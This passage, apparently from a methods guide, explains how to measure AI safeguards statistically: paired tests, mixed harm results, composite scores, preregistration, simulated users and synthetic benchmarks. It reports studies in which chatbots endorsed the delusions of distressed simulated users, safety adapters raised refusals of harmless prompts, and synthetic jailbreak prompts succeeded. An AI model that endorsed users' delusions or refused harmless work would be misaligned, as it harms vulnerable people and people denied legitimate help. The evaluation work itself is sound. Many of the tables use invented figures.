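In the invented example, the outcome changed for 12% of harmless requests and 18% of harmful ones. Therefore, 400 harmless requests were just enough to detect a 5-point effect, but 400 harmful requests were too few. Small effects also require many items in other designs. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) calculates that detecting a 5-point rise in how often a judge reverses its verdict takes about 185 items, and a 3-point rise takes 477.

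A tester can plan the study in five steps:

1. **Choose the smallest effect that matters** for each main outcome. If the aim is to show that nothing important changed, choose a margin and use the equivalence formula instead.
2. **Run a pilot** of perhaps 100 items of each kind, separate from the main test, to estimate d. Running each arm twice also gives the answer noise and can serve as the baseline-against-baseline test. A pilot this small is imprecise. If 12 of 100 results change, the true share could be anywhere from about 6% to 20%, so it is safer to plan for a figure near the top of that range.
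3. **Calculate n**, then multiply it by the design effect if the items come in clusters.
4. **Allow for multiple tests and missed effects.** Correcting for two main outcomes adds about 21% to the number of items. An 80% chance of detection means missing one real effect in five, and raising the chance to 90% takes about a third more items.
5. **Compare the result with the budget.** If answer noise is large, repeated runs may reduce the number of items needed. Otherwise the tester has to find more items or accept a less sensitive test, and should publish the smallest effect it could reliably detect.

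Standard calculators are easy to misuse at the third step. In Kotawala's example, two systems score 65% and 60%, with a correlation of 0.30 between their results, and the correct paired sample size is 1,028. G*Power, a popular free program, gives 736 for each arm. A user who multiplies that by 1 − 0.30 to allow for pairing gets 515, about half the correct number. The formula above avoids this error because it starts from the items that change. It also performed well on real data. When Kotawala drew samples of the recommended size from three of the leaderboard comparisons, McNemar's test detected the difference 80% to 83% of the time.

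These calculations account only for chance, not for mistakes by the judge, and a larger sample doesn't remove bias in the judge's labels.

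## How should mixed results be reported?

In the invented example, the full stack cut fulfilled harmful requests from 80 to 20. Suppose the 400 requests cover four categories of harm, with 100 requests in each:

| Invented example, of 100 requests per category | Fulfilled by model alone | Fulfilled by full stack | Newly refused | Newly fulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category A | 40 | 3 | 37 | 0 |
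| Category B | 25 | 4 | 21 | 0 |
| Category C | 10 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Category D | 5 | 10 | 1 | 6 |
| All four | 80 | 20 | 66 | 6 |

Results are mixed when some outcomes or groups improve and others get worse. In this comparison, harmful compliance fell by three-quarters overall but doubled in category D. The report has to mention that increase without claiming more than the seven changed results can support.

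### How strong is the evidence on category D?

If the safeguards made no difference in category D, the chance of a split at least as uneven as 6 to 1 would be 2 × (1 + 7)/2⁷ = 0.125 by the exact version of McNemar's test, so the increase could easily be chance. The paired formula gives a change of +5 points with a 95% interval from about −0.1 to +10.1, though it is only a rough guide with so few changes. Category C also had seven changes, all of them improvements, and its exact p-value of 0.016 remains significant after Holm's correction for four categories.

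All six new failures are in category D. The model alone refused 320 requests, 95 of them in D. If the six failures had fallen at random among those 320, the chance of all six landing in D would be about 0.06%. This is good evidence that D differs from the other categories, but only weak evidence that the safeguards made the model's performance there worse. D may contain more borderline requests, which the model answers differently from run to run. Running the model alone on D again would help check this.

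A fair report of category D would read, "In category D, fulfilled requests rose from 5 to 10 of 100 (6 newly fulfilled, 1 newly refused, exact p = 0.125). This may be chance, but the data are also compatible with a rise of about 10 points." Other summaries would be misleading. "The safeguards cut harmful compliance by 75%" is true but hides the increase in category D. "No category showed a significant increase" is also true, but it sounds reassuring when the data are compatible with a rise of 10 points. "The safeguards double harmful compliance in category D" presents a possible chance result as an established effect.

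*Strengthening the reporting of harms of all interventions in clinical trials* (Abdel Shaheed, Maher and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes adverse events, which are anything bad that happens to a patient during a trial, from adverse reactions, which are those the treatment caused. The six new failures are comparable to adverse events. To find out whether the safeguards caused them, the tester would need about 210 new category D requests for an 80% chance of detecting a true 5-point rise.

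### Six failures against one

In *PresenceBench*, Arroyo Gallego, Ruiz Moreno and colleagues (2026) faced a similar imbalance with real models. They tested adding a description of the user's current state, such as how focused or steady the person is, before the system prompt. In one arm, the added text also included instructions for adapting the answer. This is a personalisation feature, not a safeguard, but the comparison works the same way. The researchers work for Area 2 AI, which develops the feature.

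Human raters checked 360 cases for safety failures and found 13. An answer would fail, for example, if it told someone with stroke symptoms to wait until tomorrow. Six of 72 cases failed with the state and the instructions, compared with 1 of 72 for the plain model. The difference was 6.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.6 to +15.7). The p-value was 0.116, or 0.579 after Holm's correction across the safety comparisons.

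The researchers call this a "sparse observed imbalance, not an attributable effect" and describe it as "hypothesis-generating". They mention it in the abstract, although it counts against their employer's product. They suggest that the feature might cause harm if a model softens an urgent instruction because it was told that the user has little capacity.

The interval includes a rise of nearly 16 points, so the corrected p-value of 0.579 is not evidence that the feature is safe. The study would have needed about 150 cases per arm for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference as large as the observed one.

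A breakdown of failures by model within each arm would have helped show whether one model caused the imbalance. Eight of the 13 failures came from DeepSeek V4 Pro and none from GPT-5.6 Terra, but the published table lists models and arms separately. It also covers only two of the five arms, leaving out one that gave models instructions meant for a different user state. If that arm also had many failures, the cause would more likely be the instructions in general than the user's state.

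### Safer but less capable

A safeguard can also damage abilities unrelated to safety. In *SafeRI*, Ma, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter for models that read both images and text. The adapter is a small set of extra weights that steers answers towards safety while the original weights stay frozen. It is a borderline case of a safeguard because it changes the model's own calculations. They compared the model alone, the model with the adapter always on, and the model with a small detector that switches the adapter on when the answer seems about to become unsafe.

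| Qwen3.5-9B, scores out of 100 | Safety, average of five tests | XSTest, one of the five | General ability, average of three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model alone | 86.56 | 90.50 | 67.85 |
| Adapter always on | 89.41 | 81.33 | 60.44 |
| Adapter on when needed | 88.88 | 90.50 | 67.64 |

The always-on adapter raised the safety average by 2.9 points and lowered general ability by 7.4. The selective version kept most of the safety gain, and its 0.2-point loss of general ability was smaller than the variation between training runs.

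The safety average also hides a loss on XSTest. With the adapter always on, the XSTest score fell by 9.2 points, probably because the model refused more of the harmless prompts. A 13.8-point rise on MSSBench, which tests whether a model notices dangers in an image, more than offset this in the average. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that "aggregate changes conceal benchmark-level variation".

Results differed on the other three models. On Qwen3.5-2B, the always-on adapter lowered even the safety average, from 86.54 to 84.68. On Llama3.2-Vision-11B, the always-on adapter gave a higher safety average than the selective version, and the selective version lost 4 points on XSTest.

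Some of the selective version's advantage may come from tuning. Ma and colleagues chose the detector's threshold by trying five values on Qwen3.5-9B, using tests most of which also appear in the main results. Three of the five values gave a worse average score than the model got alone. New test items would give a fairer estimate.

### Three ways to reach a verdict

An operator eventually has to decide whether to use the safeguards. One approach is to combine the outcomes into a weighted composite score. In the invented example, the full stack refuses 15 points more of the harmful requests and answers 10 points fewer of the harmless ones. If refusing harmful requests has weight w and answering harmless ones has weight 1 − w, the score changes by

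15w − 10(1 − w) = 25w − 10

The full stack therefore scores higher if w is above 0.4. Publishing this break-even weight is more useful than publishing one score, because readers can compare the weight with their own priorities. For Qwen3.5-9B, the always-on adapter scores higher than the selective one only if safety gets more than 93% of the weight.

A second approach is to set a minimum safety standard and rank the systems that meet it by usefulness. The third is to publish every outcome in a table and let readers judge the results.

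*SAGE* (Eslamimehr, 2026) applied both the composite and the minimum standard to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The study compares models rather than safeguards, but the scoring problem is the same. The composite gave 45% of the weight to safety on harmful requests, 25% to helpfulness on harmless ones, 15% to offering a safe alternative and 15% to avoiding false refusals.

A composite score lets helpfulness make up for harm. Of the eight models with enough data for a score, GPT-5.5 had the worst harmful-compliance score, 0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1, but came sixth on the composite. It ranked above GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, which did slightly better on harm but were less helpful.

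With a minimum standard, the ranking depended on where Eslamimehr set the limit. With a harm score limit of 0.034, all eight models passed and the order stayed the same. With a limit of zero, all four OpenAI models failed, and GPT-5.5 ranked last among them on safety. Someone who sets the limit after seeing the scores can therefore choose which models pass.

Eslamimehr also tested the composite with 100,000 random sets of weights. Claude Haiku 4.5 won with 60% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the other 40%. Haiku's larger share is weak evidence that it is better, because it mostly reflects two tiny gaps in the scores. The two models tied on harm and false refusals. Haiku led by 0.025 on helpfulness and trailed by about 0.017 on safe alternatives, so it won whenever the weight on helpfulness was more than about two-thirds of the weight on safe alternatives, as it is in about 60% of random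 draws. Requiring a high weight for safety changed almost nothing, because the two models had the same safety score.

Changing the weights also doesn't measure how uncertain the scores are. Only 449 of 1,588 attempts to have a model judge an answer succeeded, which left 30 to 47 judged answers per model. With so few, a handful of ratings could create or remove gaps as small as those between Haiku and Sonnet. Haiku had 30 judged answers, some of them to harmless requests. Even if all 30 requests had been harmful, finding no harmful answers would be compatible with a true rate of harmful answers of up to about 9.5%. The study therefore can't show that Haiku meets a limit of 3.4%, let alone zero.

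A minimum standard works better when applied to the upper end of the confidence interval than to the measured rate. Suppose the operator in the invented example accepts at most 10% harmful compliance in any category. The full stack just passes on measured rates, with exactly 10% in category D. But the upper end of D's 95% confidence interval is about 16%, so the test has not shown that the stack meets the standard. If the 10% limit applied only to the overall rate, the stack would pass easily, and the operator would not have to check D.

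A full table avoids these problems, but it doesn't settle the decision, and its author can still emphasise the favourable rows. For severe harms, the safest basis for a decision is a limit for each category, set in advance and checked against the upper end of the interval. The operator can then weigh the remaining outcomes and publish the full table so that others can disagree with the decision.

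### What the report should contain

Medical researchers have had this problem for decades. Their main reporting checklist, CONSORT, dates from 1996. According to *Reporting of harms data in RCTs*, the 2001 version had only one item on harms, and trial reports continued to cover benefits much more thoroughly. A separate extension on harms followed in 2004. The latest edition, which Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) present in *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, includes parts of that extension in its 30 items. Most of them carry over to safeguard tests:

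| Part of the report | What to include | Related CONSORT 2025 items |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes and harms | The main outcomes and the harms to look for, chosen before the test, with the scoring rule for each | 7, 14, 15 |
| Item-level transitions | How many items improved, worsened or stayed the same in each comparison | None |
| Subgroups | Counts and intervals for every planned group, including those with no clear change | 28 |
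| Latency and cost | Waiting time and price per request, separately for harmful and harmless requests | None |
| Exclusions | Missing, unreadable and discarded answers in each arm, with reasons | 22b |
| Planned or not | Which analyses the tester planned and which came later, with any changes to the plan | 10, 21d, 28 |

CONSORT also recommends reporting all harms in each group and both absolute and relative effects. In category D, the relative effect is a doubling and the absolute effect is 5 points. The report should give both, since a doubling sounds alarming and 5 points sounds minor.

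Reports of latency should describe the requests that were timed. Ma and colleagues timed their three versions on 20 harmful requests. The model alone took 7.5 seconds per request, the selective adapter 8.9 and the always-on adapter 5.0. The always-on version finished sooner because it wrote short refusals, although it produced fewer words per second than either of the others. These times are a poor guide to how long an ordinary user would wait.

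Lower cost can be misleading too. The added instructions in *PresenceBench* made the input about four times as long, but the cost per answer fell by 22% to 47% because the models wrote less. Arroyo Gallego and colleagues do not call this a gain in efficiency, because they had not shown that the answers were still as accurate.

Exclusions can affect some groups more than others. Eslamimehr could not score Claude Opus 4.6 or 4.7 because neither had a judged answer on chemical and biological risks, and reports that this was a failure of the judging rather than the models. Filling those gaps with zeros or averages would have produced a misleading score.

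The tester should also look for harms nobody expected. *Side-effects of mdma-assisted psychotherapy* quotes an earlier CONSORT checklist for harms, under which researchers should describe how they identified outcomes they had not specified in advance. In a safeguard test, someone could read every answer that changed between arms, including those whose label stayed the same.

Having a checklist doesn't ensure researchers follow it. Of the eight trials in that review, only three had adequately defined both benefits and harms in advance. In *Assessment of Harms Reporting Quality in Randomized Controlled Trials of Aesthetic Rhinoplasty*, 14 of 58 trials had done so.

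### Preregistration

Researchers can preregister a study to show that they chose their outcomes in advance. Before collecting data, they post a dated plan in a public registry that lists their hypotheses, outcomes, exclusions and analyses. Readers can then tell confirmatory results, which test a prediction from the plan, from exploratory ones, which the researchers noticed along the way. If the tester in the invented example had registered a prediction about category D, a later increase there would be more convincing than one found by searching the categories.

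Gringras calls preregistration "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. Researchers can still change a preregistered plan openly, as Gringras did in the scaffold study. Gringras had registered a set of questions as a test of flattery, then realised that they tested factual knowledge about AI, and so registered a new flattery test in an addendum and kept the old questions as a comparison with no safety content. The experiment on question formats followed a plan fixed before it ran, but Gringras labels it exploratory because the idea came from the study's earlier results.

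Preregistration gives weaker protection here than in medicine. A drug trial takes years, but a tester can run 800 requests in an afternoon, look at the results and then register a plan that fits them. Having someone else hold the test items until the plan is registered would prevent this.

Eslamimehr proposes another precaution for a follow-up study with 600 harmful requests and 600 harmless ones. The researchers would use 40% of the requests to find the two models that differ most, then settle on an analysis and test that difference on the unopened 60%. The same method could check a suspicious category of harm if it has enough requests to split, but Category D, with only 100, is too small.

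### Specification curves

Even a detailed plan contains choices that another researcher could reasonably have made differently. In a multiverse analysis, researchers repeat the analysis with every reasonable combination of these choices. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) describes one way to present the results, a specification curve, which plots the estimates in order of size and shows which choices produced each one.

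Gringras listed 29 such choices for the scaffold study. The main curve varied three of them (which benchmarks to include, which models to include, and how to treat unreadable answers), which gave 18 combinations. A broader, exploratory curve varied nine choices and gave 384 combinations.

A small version is possible for false refusals in the invented example. Suppose that 40 of the full stack's 60 refusals of harmless requests were empty answers from a filter and the other 20 were clarifying questions, while all 20 of the model's own refusals were explicit:

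| Empty answers | Clarifying questions | Change in false-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | Count as answers | −5.0 points |
| Left out | Count as refusals | +0.6 points |
| Count as refusals | Count as answers | +5.0 points |
| Count as refusals | Count as refusals | +10.0 points |

The same answers can make the safeguards look slightly helpful or quite detrimental. A blocked answer is a refusal, so only the last two rows belong on the curve. The correct result is a rise of 5 to 10 points, depending on how one classifies clarifying questions.

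Researchers disagree about how to read these curves. *IPMAN* (2026) distinguishes an estimate-centred reading, which looks at the overall spread of results, from a specification-centred one, which examines how particular choices change them. It cites a political science analysis with 3.6 billion combinations of choices, whose results seemed to show that research in the field was not robust. As the table shows, adding poor combinations can easily inflate or deflate the share that supports a finding, so the specification-centred reading is usually more informative.

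*Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) used a curve in this way to re-examine a published study. Only a few of the alternative analyses gave a result similar to the original. The curve showed that the outcome depended heavily on how the analysis represented time, while one technical setting made no visible difference. A safeguard report can likewise name the analysis choice that most affects the result and give the result under each reasonable option.

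## Can simulated users stand in for real ones?

Most tests so far have scored one answer to one request. Some safeguards have to work over a whole conversation, because a user can reword a request after a refusal or reveal only gradually that something is wrong. Recruiting people to test these safeguards is slow, and it would be unethical to ask suicidal or deluded people to try a chatbot that might harm them. Testers therefore often use a simulated user, a language model instructed to play the human side of the conversation. The instructions usually include a persona, which may be as short as an age and a sex.

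A paired design weakens once a conversation begins, because the arms may share only the opening message. If the model alone answers that message and the full stack asks a question instead, the simulated user responds to different replies in each arm. A few messages later, the conversations may be quite different.

Real users would also react differently to different replies, so part of this divergence is an effect of the safeguard, though the simulator can contribute to it too.

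### How a safeguard can change the simulated person

Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Intervention* that a simulated user can become a different person in each arm. A persona such as "a 30-year-old man" leaves out nearly everything about him. To write plausible messages, the language model playing him infers the missing traits from the whole conversation, including the chatbot's replies, which differ between arms.

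In one example, two health coaches talk to the same simulated man. One coach discusses exercise in technical terms, so the model simulating him may start writing as a serious athlete. The other gives only general advice, so the model may write as someone less active. If the man reports being happier with the second coach, that coach may be better, or the model may have switched to simulating someone who is easier to please.

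Language models learn from human writing, in which certain kinds of people tend to have certain kinds of conversation, so changing a coach's manner can also change what kind of patient the model simulates. In a randomised trial with real patients, the coach's manner can't change what kind of person the patient was beforehand. Lin and colleagues conclude that an experiment with simulated users is more like an observational study, in which people who received different treatments may have differed from the start.

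Let A be 1 with the safeguard on and 0 with it off, and let Y be the outcome. L stands for the traits in the persona, and x for a full set of traits, including those the persona leaves out. The true average effect compares the arms over one fixed mix of people:

true effect = Σₓ P(x | L) × [E(Y | A = 1, x) − E(Y | A = 0, x)]

The simulation gives each arm its own mix:

observed effect = Σₓ P(x | L, A = 1) × E(Y | A = 1, x) − Σₓ P(x | L, A = 0) × E(Y | A = 0, x)

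If both arms have the same mix of people, the observed effect equals the true effect. Otherwise, it also includes a bias from comparing different people.

Suppose that, in an invented conversation test, some users intend harm from the start and others are only curious. Those who intend harm try harder, so they get harmful help more often. In the real population, 40% intend harm. In the simulation, the safeguard's firm refusals lead the simulator to play mostly curious people:

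| Invented conversation test | Model alone | With safeguard | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful help to users who intend harm | 40% | 30% | −10 points |
| Harmful help to curious users | 10% | 5% | −5 points |
| Average if 40% intend harm in both arms | 22% | 15% | −7 points |
| Simulated users who intend harm | 60% | 20% | −40 points |
| Average in the simulation | 28% | 10% | −18 points |

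The true effect is −7 points and the bias is −11, so the simulation makes the safeguard look more than twice as effective as it is. If the refusals had led the simulator to play more people who intended harm, the bias would have been positive.

Drift is a change in traits the simulated user had before the conversation. If a real user would give up after a firm refusal, a simulated user giving up is an effect of the safeguard rather than drift.

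### Asking about traits that should not change

Lin and colleagues detect drift using negative control outcomes, which are answers that the intervention should not be able to affect. Unlike a placebo safeguard, which changes what the system receives, a negative control is an extra measurement. After each conversation, the tester asks the simulated user about a stable trait such as race or citizenship. Each question goes to a separate copy of the conversation so that one answer cannot influence the next.

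The difference between the arms' answers is measured by the total variation distance:

distance = ½ Σ |P(z | A = 1, L) − P(z | A = 0, L)|

where the sum runs over every possible answer z. The distance is 0 if the answers have the same distribution in both arms and 1 if the arms have no answers in common. Suppose the tester asks about education:

| Invented answers | Model alone | With safeguard | Gap |
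|---|---|---|---|
| University degree | 50% | 30% | 20 points |
| Some college | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| School only | 20% | 30% | 10 points |

The distance is half of 40 percentage points, or 0.20. At least a fifth of the users in one arm would have to give a different answer for the two distributions to match. This is evidence of drift, but it doesn't show how much the drift has changed the safeguard's measured effect.

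Small samples produce a positive distance between arms even without drift. If a simulated user answers a yes-or-no question at random, the average distance is about 0.10 with 30 answers per arm and about 0.25 with five. Lin and colleagues calculate the distance for each persona and then average the results, which does not remove this error. A tester can measure the error with a null test on one arm.

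The choice of question also affects whether drift is detected. A simulated user's attitudes may drift while the user's race stays the same, so a distance near zero on race does not rule out drift. Questions closer to the topic are more sensitive, but their answers might also change because of a real effect of the intervention.

### When more detail helps

Lin and colleagues tested six models as simulated users, including Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-4-31B, GPT-OSS-20B, Gemini 3 Flash and two versions of Qwen3-30B. All but Gemini played 100 personas, with 30 trials per persona in each arm. Gemini played 10 personas, with five trials each, to save computation. The personas initially included only age and sex.

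In one experiment, the simulated users read one of two leading statements about immigration and then gave an opinion on it. In the other two, a chatbot discussed a book or a film with them, under instructions to be either positive or negative about it. The users then rated how likely they were to read or watch it.

Before any correction, the negative controls differed substantially between arms across the three experiments, though by how much depended on the model. GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-3-4B drifted very little in the film experiment. Lin and colleagues suggest that more capable models drift more because they infer more from context. The evidence for this is mixed, since Gemma-3-4B, the smallest model, drifted most in the survey.

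Their remedy was to add detail to each persona. In each round, they asked the simulated users about two more traits, chose one set of answers at random for each persona, and wrote it into the instructions for both arms. They then restarted the conversations and measured the distance again.

Adding detail to a persona does not always improve it. In the survey, the distance for several models rose at first, as the researchers added general facts about the person (region, income, education and marital status), but it eventually fell. Adding religion reduced the distance for many models in all three experiments, and adding answers to questions about the topic reduced it further in the survey. In the book and film experiments, the distance fell clearly for some models, including Gemma-4-31B, but barely changed for GPT-OSS-20B.

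The measured effect of the intervention also changed over the first few rounds and then settled, which suggests that drift had been distorting it. But Lin and colleagues did not run the experiments with people, so they cannot show that the effect settled at the right value.

Some of the added details could also hide a real effect. One survey question asked whether the US borders were secure, and the simulated users answered it after reading the leading statement. The statement might change a real person's view of the borders and, through that, their opinion on immigration. Holding the answer constant across both arms would remove that part of the effect. A safeguard tester would do better to hold constant facts that predate the conversation, such as why the user is asking and what they already know.

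### Simulated users in distress

*Lost in Delusion* simulates people researchers could hardly recruit for such a test. Its 30 personas draw on 40 reported cases of chatbots reinforcing delusions. Qwen3.6-27B played them in a total of 4,200 conversations with six chatbots. Each conversation lasted 16 turns. Each persona had two versions, one with only distress and one with the same distress plus a delusion, such as the belief that the chatbot was conscious. Both versions began with the same untroubled messages. The distress then grew on a fixed schedule, and in the last four turns the user hinted at self-harm, suicide or violence.

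When the user had delusions, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 supported the false belief in fewer than 5% of replies, compared with 41% for Llama-3.3-70B and 53% to 61% for three smaller models. Delusions also made the smaller models less likely to direct the user to professional or other support. OLMo-3-7B did this at least once during the last four turns in 66% of conversations with distress alone, but in 22% of those with delusions.

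The weaker models detected the user's distress but often accepted the delusion instead of suggesting help. When instructed to assess the distress before replying, the models rated it as moderate in at least 88% of the final turns with delusions and 94% of those without.

In the second part of the study, the researchers kept the models frozen and ran the four weaker chatbots under eight prompting conditions, including a plain baseline, a standing safety prompt, and instructions to assess the user's distress or delusions before replying. Assessing distress cut the odds of a worse score for enabling harm by 64% when the user had no delusion, but left them almost unchanged when the user had one (0.36 × 2.69 = 0.97 times the baseline odds).

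The only safeguard that clearly reduced support for false beliefs assessed messages for delusions and then wrote guidance for the reply. Its assessments were unreliable. OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of the delusional messages, and Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 62% of the messages without delusions.

The simulator's instructions also limit what the study can show. Under them, the deluded user had to respond to validation with excitement or deeper conviction, and could never correct what the chatbot said about itself. The user with distress alone had no such instructions, so the two versions differed in how they reacted as well as in what they believed. Because the schedule was fixed, every user reached the dangerous final stage however well the chatbot replied. The study can therefore measure how a chatbot responds to a crisis, but not whether a safeguard prevents one.

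*Lost in Delusion* acknowledges that conversations diverge under different prompts, so its results combine the effect of each prompt with the effect of the conversation that followed. It proposes two stronger designs for future work. One replays fixed conversation histories under each condition, and the other generates replies under each condition from the same intermediate point.

### Free, replayed and branched conversations

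In a free conversation, the simulated user talks to each arm separately from the start. In a replay, the tester gives each arm the same stored conversation and scores only the next reply. In a branched design, the tester runs one conversation to a midpoint, copies it, and has a simulated user continue one copy with each arm.

| Design | What the arms share | Effect it estimates | What it misses |
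|---|---|---|---|
| Free conversation | Persona and opening | The total effect, including changes in what the user writes | Which part of the effect comes from simulator drift |
| Replay | Every earlier message | The effect on the next reply after that history | The user's reaction, and any change in the earlier conversation |
| Branch from a midpoint | Messages up to the branch | The effect of switching the safeguard on at that point | What the safeguard would have changed earlier, and any drift after the branch |

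Replaying the same stored user messages to the baseline and the protected system restores the pairing between them and keeps changes in the simulator's behavior from affecting the comparison. The stored messages can also come from real people. Histories from the same persona or conversation still form one cluster, because they are not independent.

The main difficulty with replay is choosing which replies to put in the history. Replies from the model without the safeguard may include mistakes that the safeguard would have prevented. In *Lost in Delusion*, chatbots that had accepted a delusion for several turns in a row tended to suggest help less often (a correlation of −0.44). Replaying a history with such mistakes would test whether the safeguard can rescue a conversation that has already gone wrong. To measure how the safeguard performs from the beginning, a tester should also replay histories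 recorded with the safeguard on, and report the two sets separately.

Suppose that in another test, the safeguard lowers the share of final replies that give harmful help from 20% to 12% in replays of the model's own conversations, and from 20% to 5% in free conversations. The extra 7-point drop comes from the free conversations taking a different course. It may be a real benefit, if the safeguard steers users away from trouble early, or it may be drift. Negative controls can help distinguish the two.

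Branching is a compromise. The shared first half gives the simulator more information about the person than a short persona does, which should reduce drift, although Lin and colleagues did not test this. Branching at several points would also show whether the safeguard works better early or late in the conversation.

### Simulated and real users on the same tasks

All these designs except replay with real histories depend on the simulator behaving like a person. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* with 451 people and 31 simulators. Both groups gave the same 165 customer-service tasks to the same AI agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. The simulators were more cooperative and supplied more information at once. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were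 short, compared with 29% of people's.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that the success rate also depended on which model played the user. One agent succeeded in 67.0% of shopping tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded with simulated users, it succeeded with 30.8% of American participants. Part of that gap is probably regression to the mean, because the researchers sorted the tasks by their results with simulated users.

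The simulation also matched some groups better than others. The gap between simulated and real success rates, averaged over difficulty levels, was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for those of African American Vernacular English.

An error in the success rate matters less in a safeguard test if it is the same in both arms, because it then cancels out of the difference. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, tested whether simulators get the difference right. Huang took real conversations in which a chatbot had either challenged or endorsed something the user believed, then had simulators write the user's next message. An LLM judge labelled whether each message pushed back:

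| Messages that pushed back | After an endorsement | After a challenge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 8.2% | 20.5% | +12.3 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.6% | 33.8% | +8.2 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 23.6% | 43.4% | +19.8 points |

Opus 5.5 pushed back far more often than real users, but it did react to being challenged. Luna's overall rate was closer to that of real users, but it didn't change with the chatbot's stance. Luna mostly objected when the chatbot's position was wrong, and sometimes corrected the belief Luna itself was supposed to hold. The Opus figures come from only about 200 conversations. The real conversations with challenges also differed in topic and length from those with endorsements.

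Huang studied disagreements about beliefs, not refusals of harmful requests. If the same pattern held for refusals, real users would argue more when a safeguard made the model firmer, while a simulator like Luna would apply the same pressure with or without the safeguard. A test with simulated users could then overstate how well the safeguard withstands pressure from real ones.

Other comparisons also find errors in the effect sizes that simulated users predict. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) used simulated users to predict how much people's reliance on an AI answer varies by subject area. The best simulator in the main comparison was off by an average of 8.3 points, compared with 4.6 for assuming no difference between subject areas. Wang and Hu estimate that repeating the human study would give an average error of about 3.5 points.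 The original study had only 50 participants, and Wang and Hu had its published averages but not the individual answers.

*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, 2026) found that simulated responses recovered only 39% of the human effect in an archive of experiments from the website Upworthy. An error of that size would make a real 15-point effect look like about 6 points. Adjusting the simulated results closed the gap, but the adjustment requires some human data.

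Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, ran the same four-arm experiment with 530 people and with GPT-4o playing each of them. The four arms were different chatbots, some with personalised training, so this was not a frozen-model comparison. When GPT-4o conversed freely with the chatbots, it ranked them in the same overall order of preference as people did. But it picked an individual's favourite only 32.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It did better, at 40.1%, when it judged transcripts of the person's own conversations. Simulation may therefore be adequate for a broad ranking but poor for predicting how a safeguard affects particular people.

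The simulated conversations also developed differently from the real ones. The chatbot tended to flatter more in its next reply when real users became more flattering, but less when simulated users did. Only real users brought up certain sensitive subjects, such as abortion and Israel–Palestine, and a safety test can't show how a safeguard handles subjects that its simulated users avoid.

None of these six studies tested a safeguard, so they do not show how wrong a simulated safeguard test would be. A tester can find out by repeating part of the test with people. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain to see whether the conclusions hold. This doesn't have to be expensive. Kirk and colleagues paid their 530 participants £12 an hour for an average of 52 minutes, or about £5,500 in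 total. Experimenting on users in crisis would be unethical, so for them testers have to replay existing conversations or measure safety in real use.

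## Do results on synthetic benchmarks hold in deployment?

A synthetic benchmark is a test set written or generated for testing. A tester can measure a safeguard's effect on such a set very precisely and still have a poor estimate of its effect on real users. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) says that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it".

Real traffic has a different mix of requests from a benchmark. The model may have been trained on the test items, or may respond differently to prompts that look like tests. Most benchmarks consist of single questions, while real conversations can be long. People also adapt to a safeguard once it is in place, so it may become less effective against determined misusers, and a fixed list of requests can't measure that decline.

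### A different mix of requests

The invented test has as many harmful requests as harmless ones, but almost all the requests in a real service are harmless. Suppose that a service receives a million requests and 1 in 1,000 is harmful:

| Invented service | Requests | Effect in the test | Effect in the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,000 | −15 points | 150 fewer harmful answers |
| Harmless | 999,000 | +10 points | Up to 99,900 more refusals |

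The full stack added two false refusals for every three harmful answers it prevented in the test, but it could add as many as 666 false refusals for every harmful answer it prevents in the service.

The 99,900 is an upper bound because the tester chose harmless items that look alarming. Most real requests, such as a request for a recipe, do not, and the safeguards should refuse fewer of them. Let a be the share of harmless requests that look as alarming as the test items, and let e be the rise in the refusal rate on all the others:

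added refusals = 999,000 × [0.10a + e(1 − a)]

If 1% of harmless requests look alarming and the safeguards never refuse the rest, the safeguards add 999 refusals. If refusals of ordinary requests also rise by a tenth of a percentage point, the number of added refusals doubles to about 2,000. The invented test has no ordinary requests, so it can't be used to estimate e, the rise in their refusal rate. To detect so small a rise, an operator would need a large, separate sample of ordinary requests.

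The mix of harmful requests matters too. In the four categories of harm from the invented example, the full stack changed harmful compliance by −37, −21, −7 and +5 points. The 15-point fall is their plain average, because the test had 100 requests in each category. To reweight it for a real service, the tester multiplies each category's effect by that category's share of real harmful requests:

effect in use = Σₖ wₖ × Δₖ

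If categories A and B each made up 10% of harmful requests and C and D each made up 40%, the harmful answer rate would fall by 6.6 points, or 66 fewer harmful answers per 1,000 harmful requests instead of 150. The rise in category D may be due to chance, and without it there would be 86 fewer. Reweighting also assumes that the effect within each category is the same in the test and in use, and it can't account for kinds of harm that the test left out.

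### One safeguard on test prompts and live traffic

Anthropic has measured one safeguard on both. Constitutional Classifiers are input and output classifiers trained on synthetic examples, which a language model generates from a written list of what is and isn't allowed. Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe a first prototype that refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a real product. They then built a less strict version to protect Claude 3.5 Sonnet against requests about chemical weapons:

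| | Model alone | With classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic attack prompts that succeeded | 86% | 4.4% |
| Refusals in 5,000 live conversations | Baseline | +0.38 points |
| Computing cost | Baseline | +23.7% |

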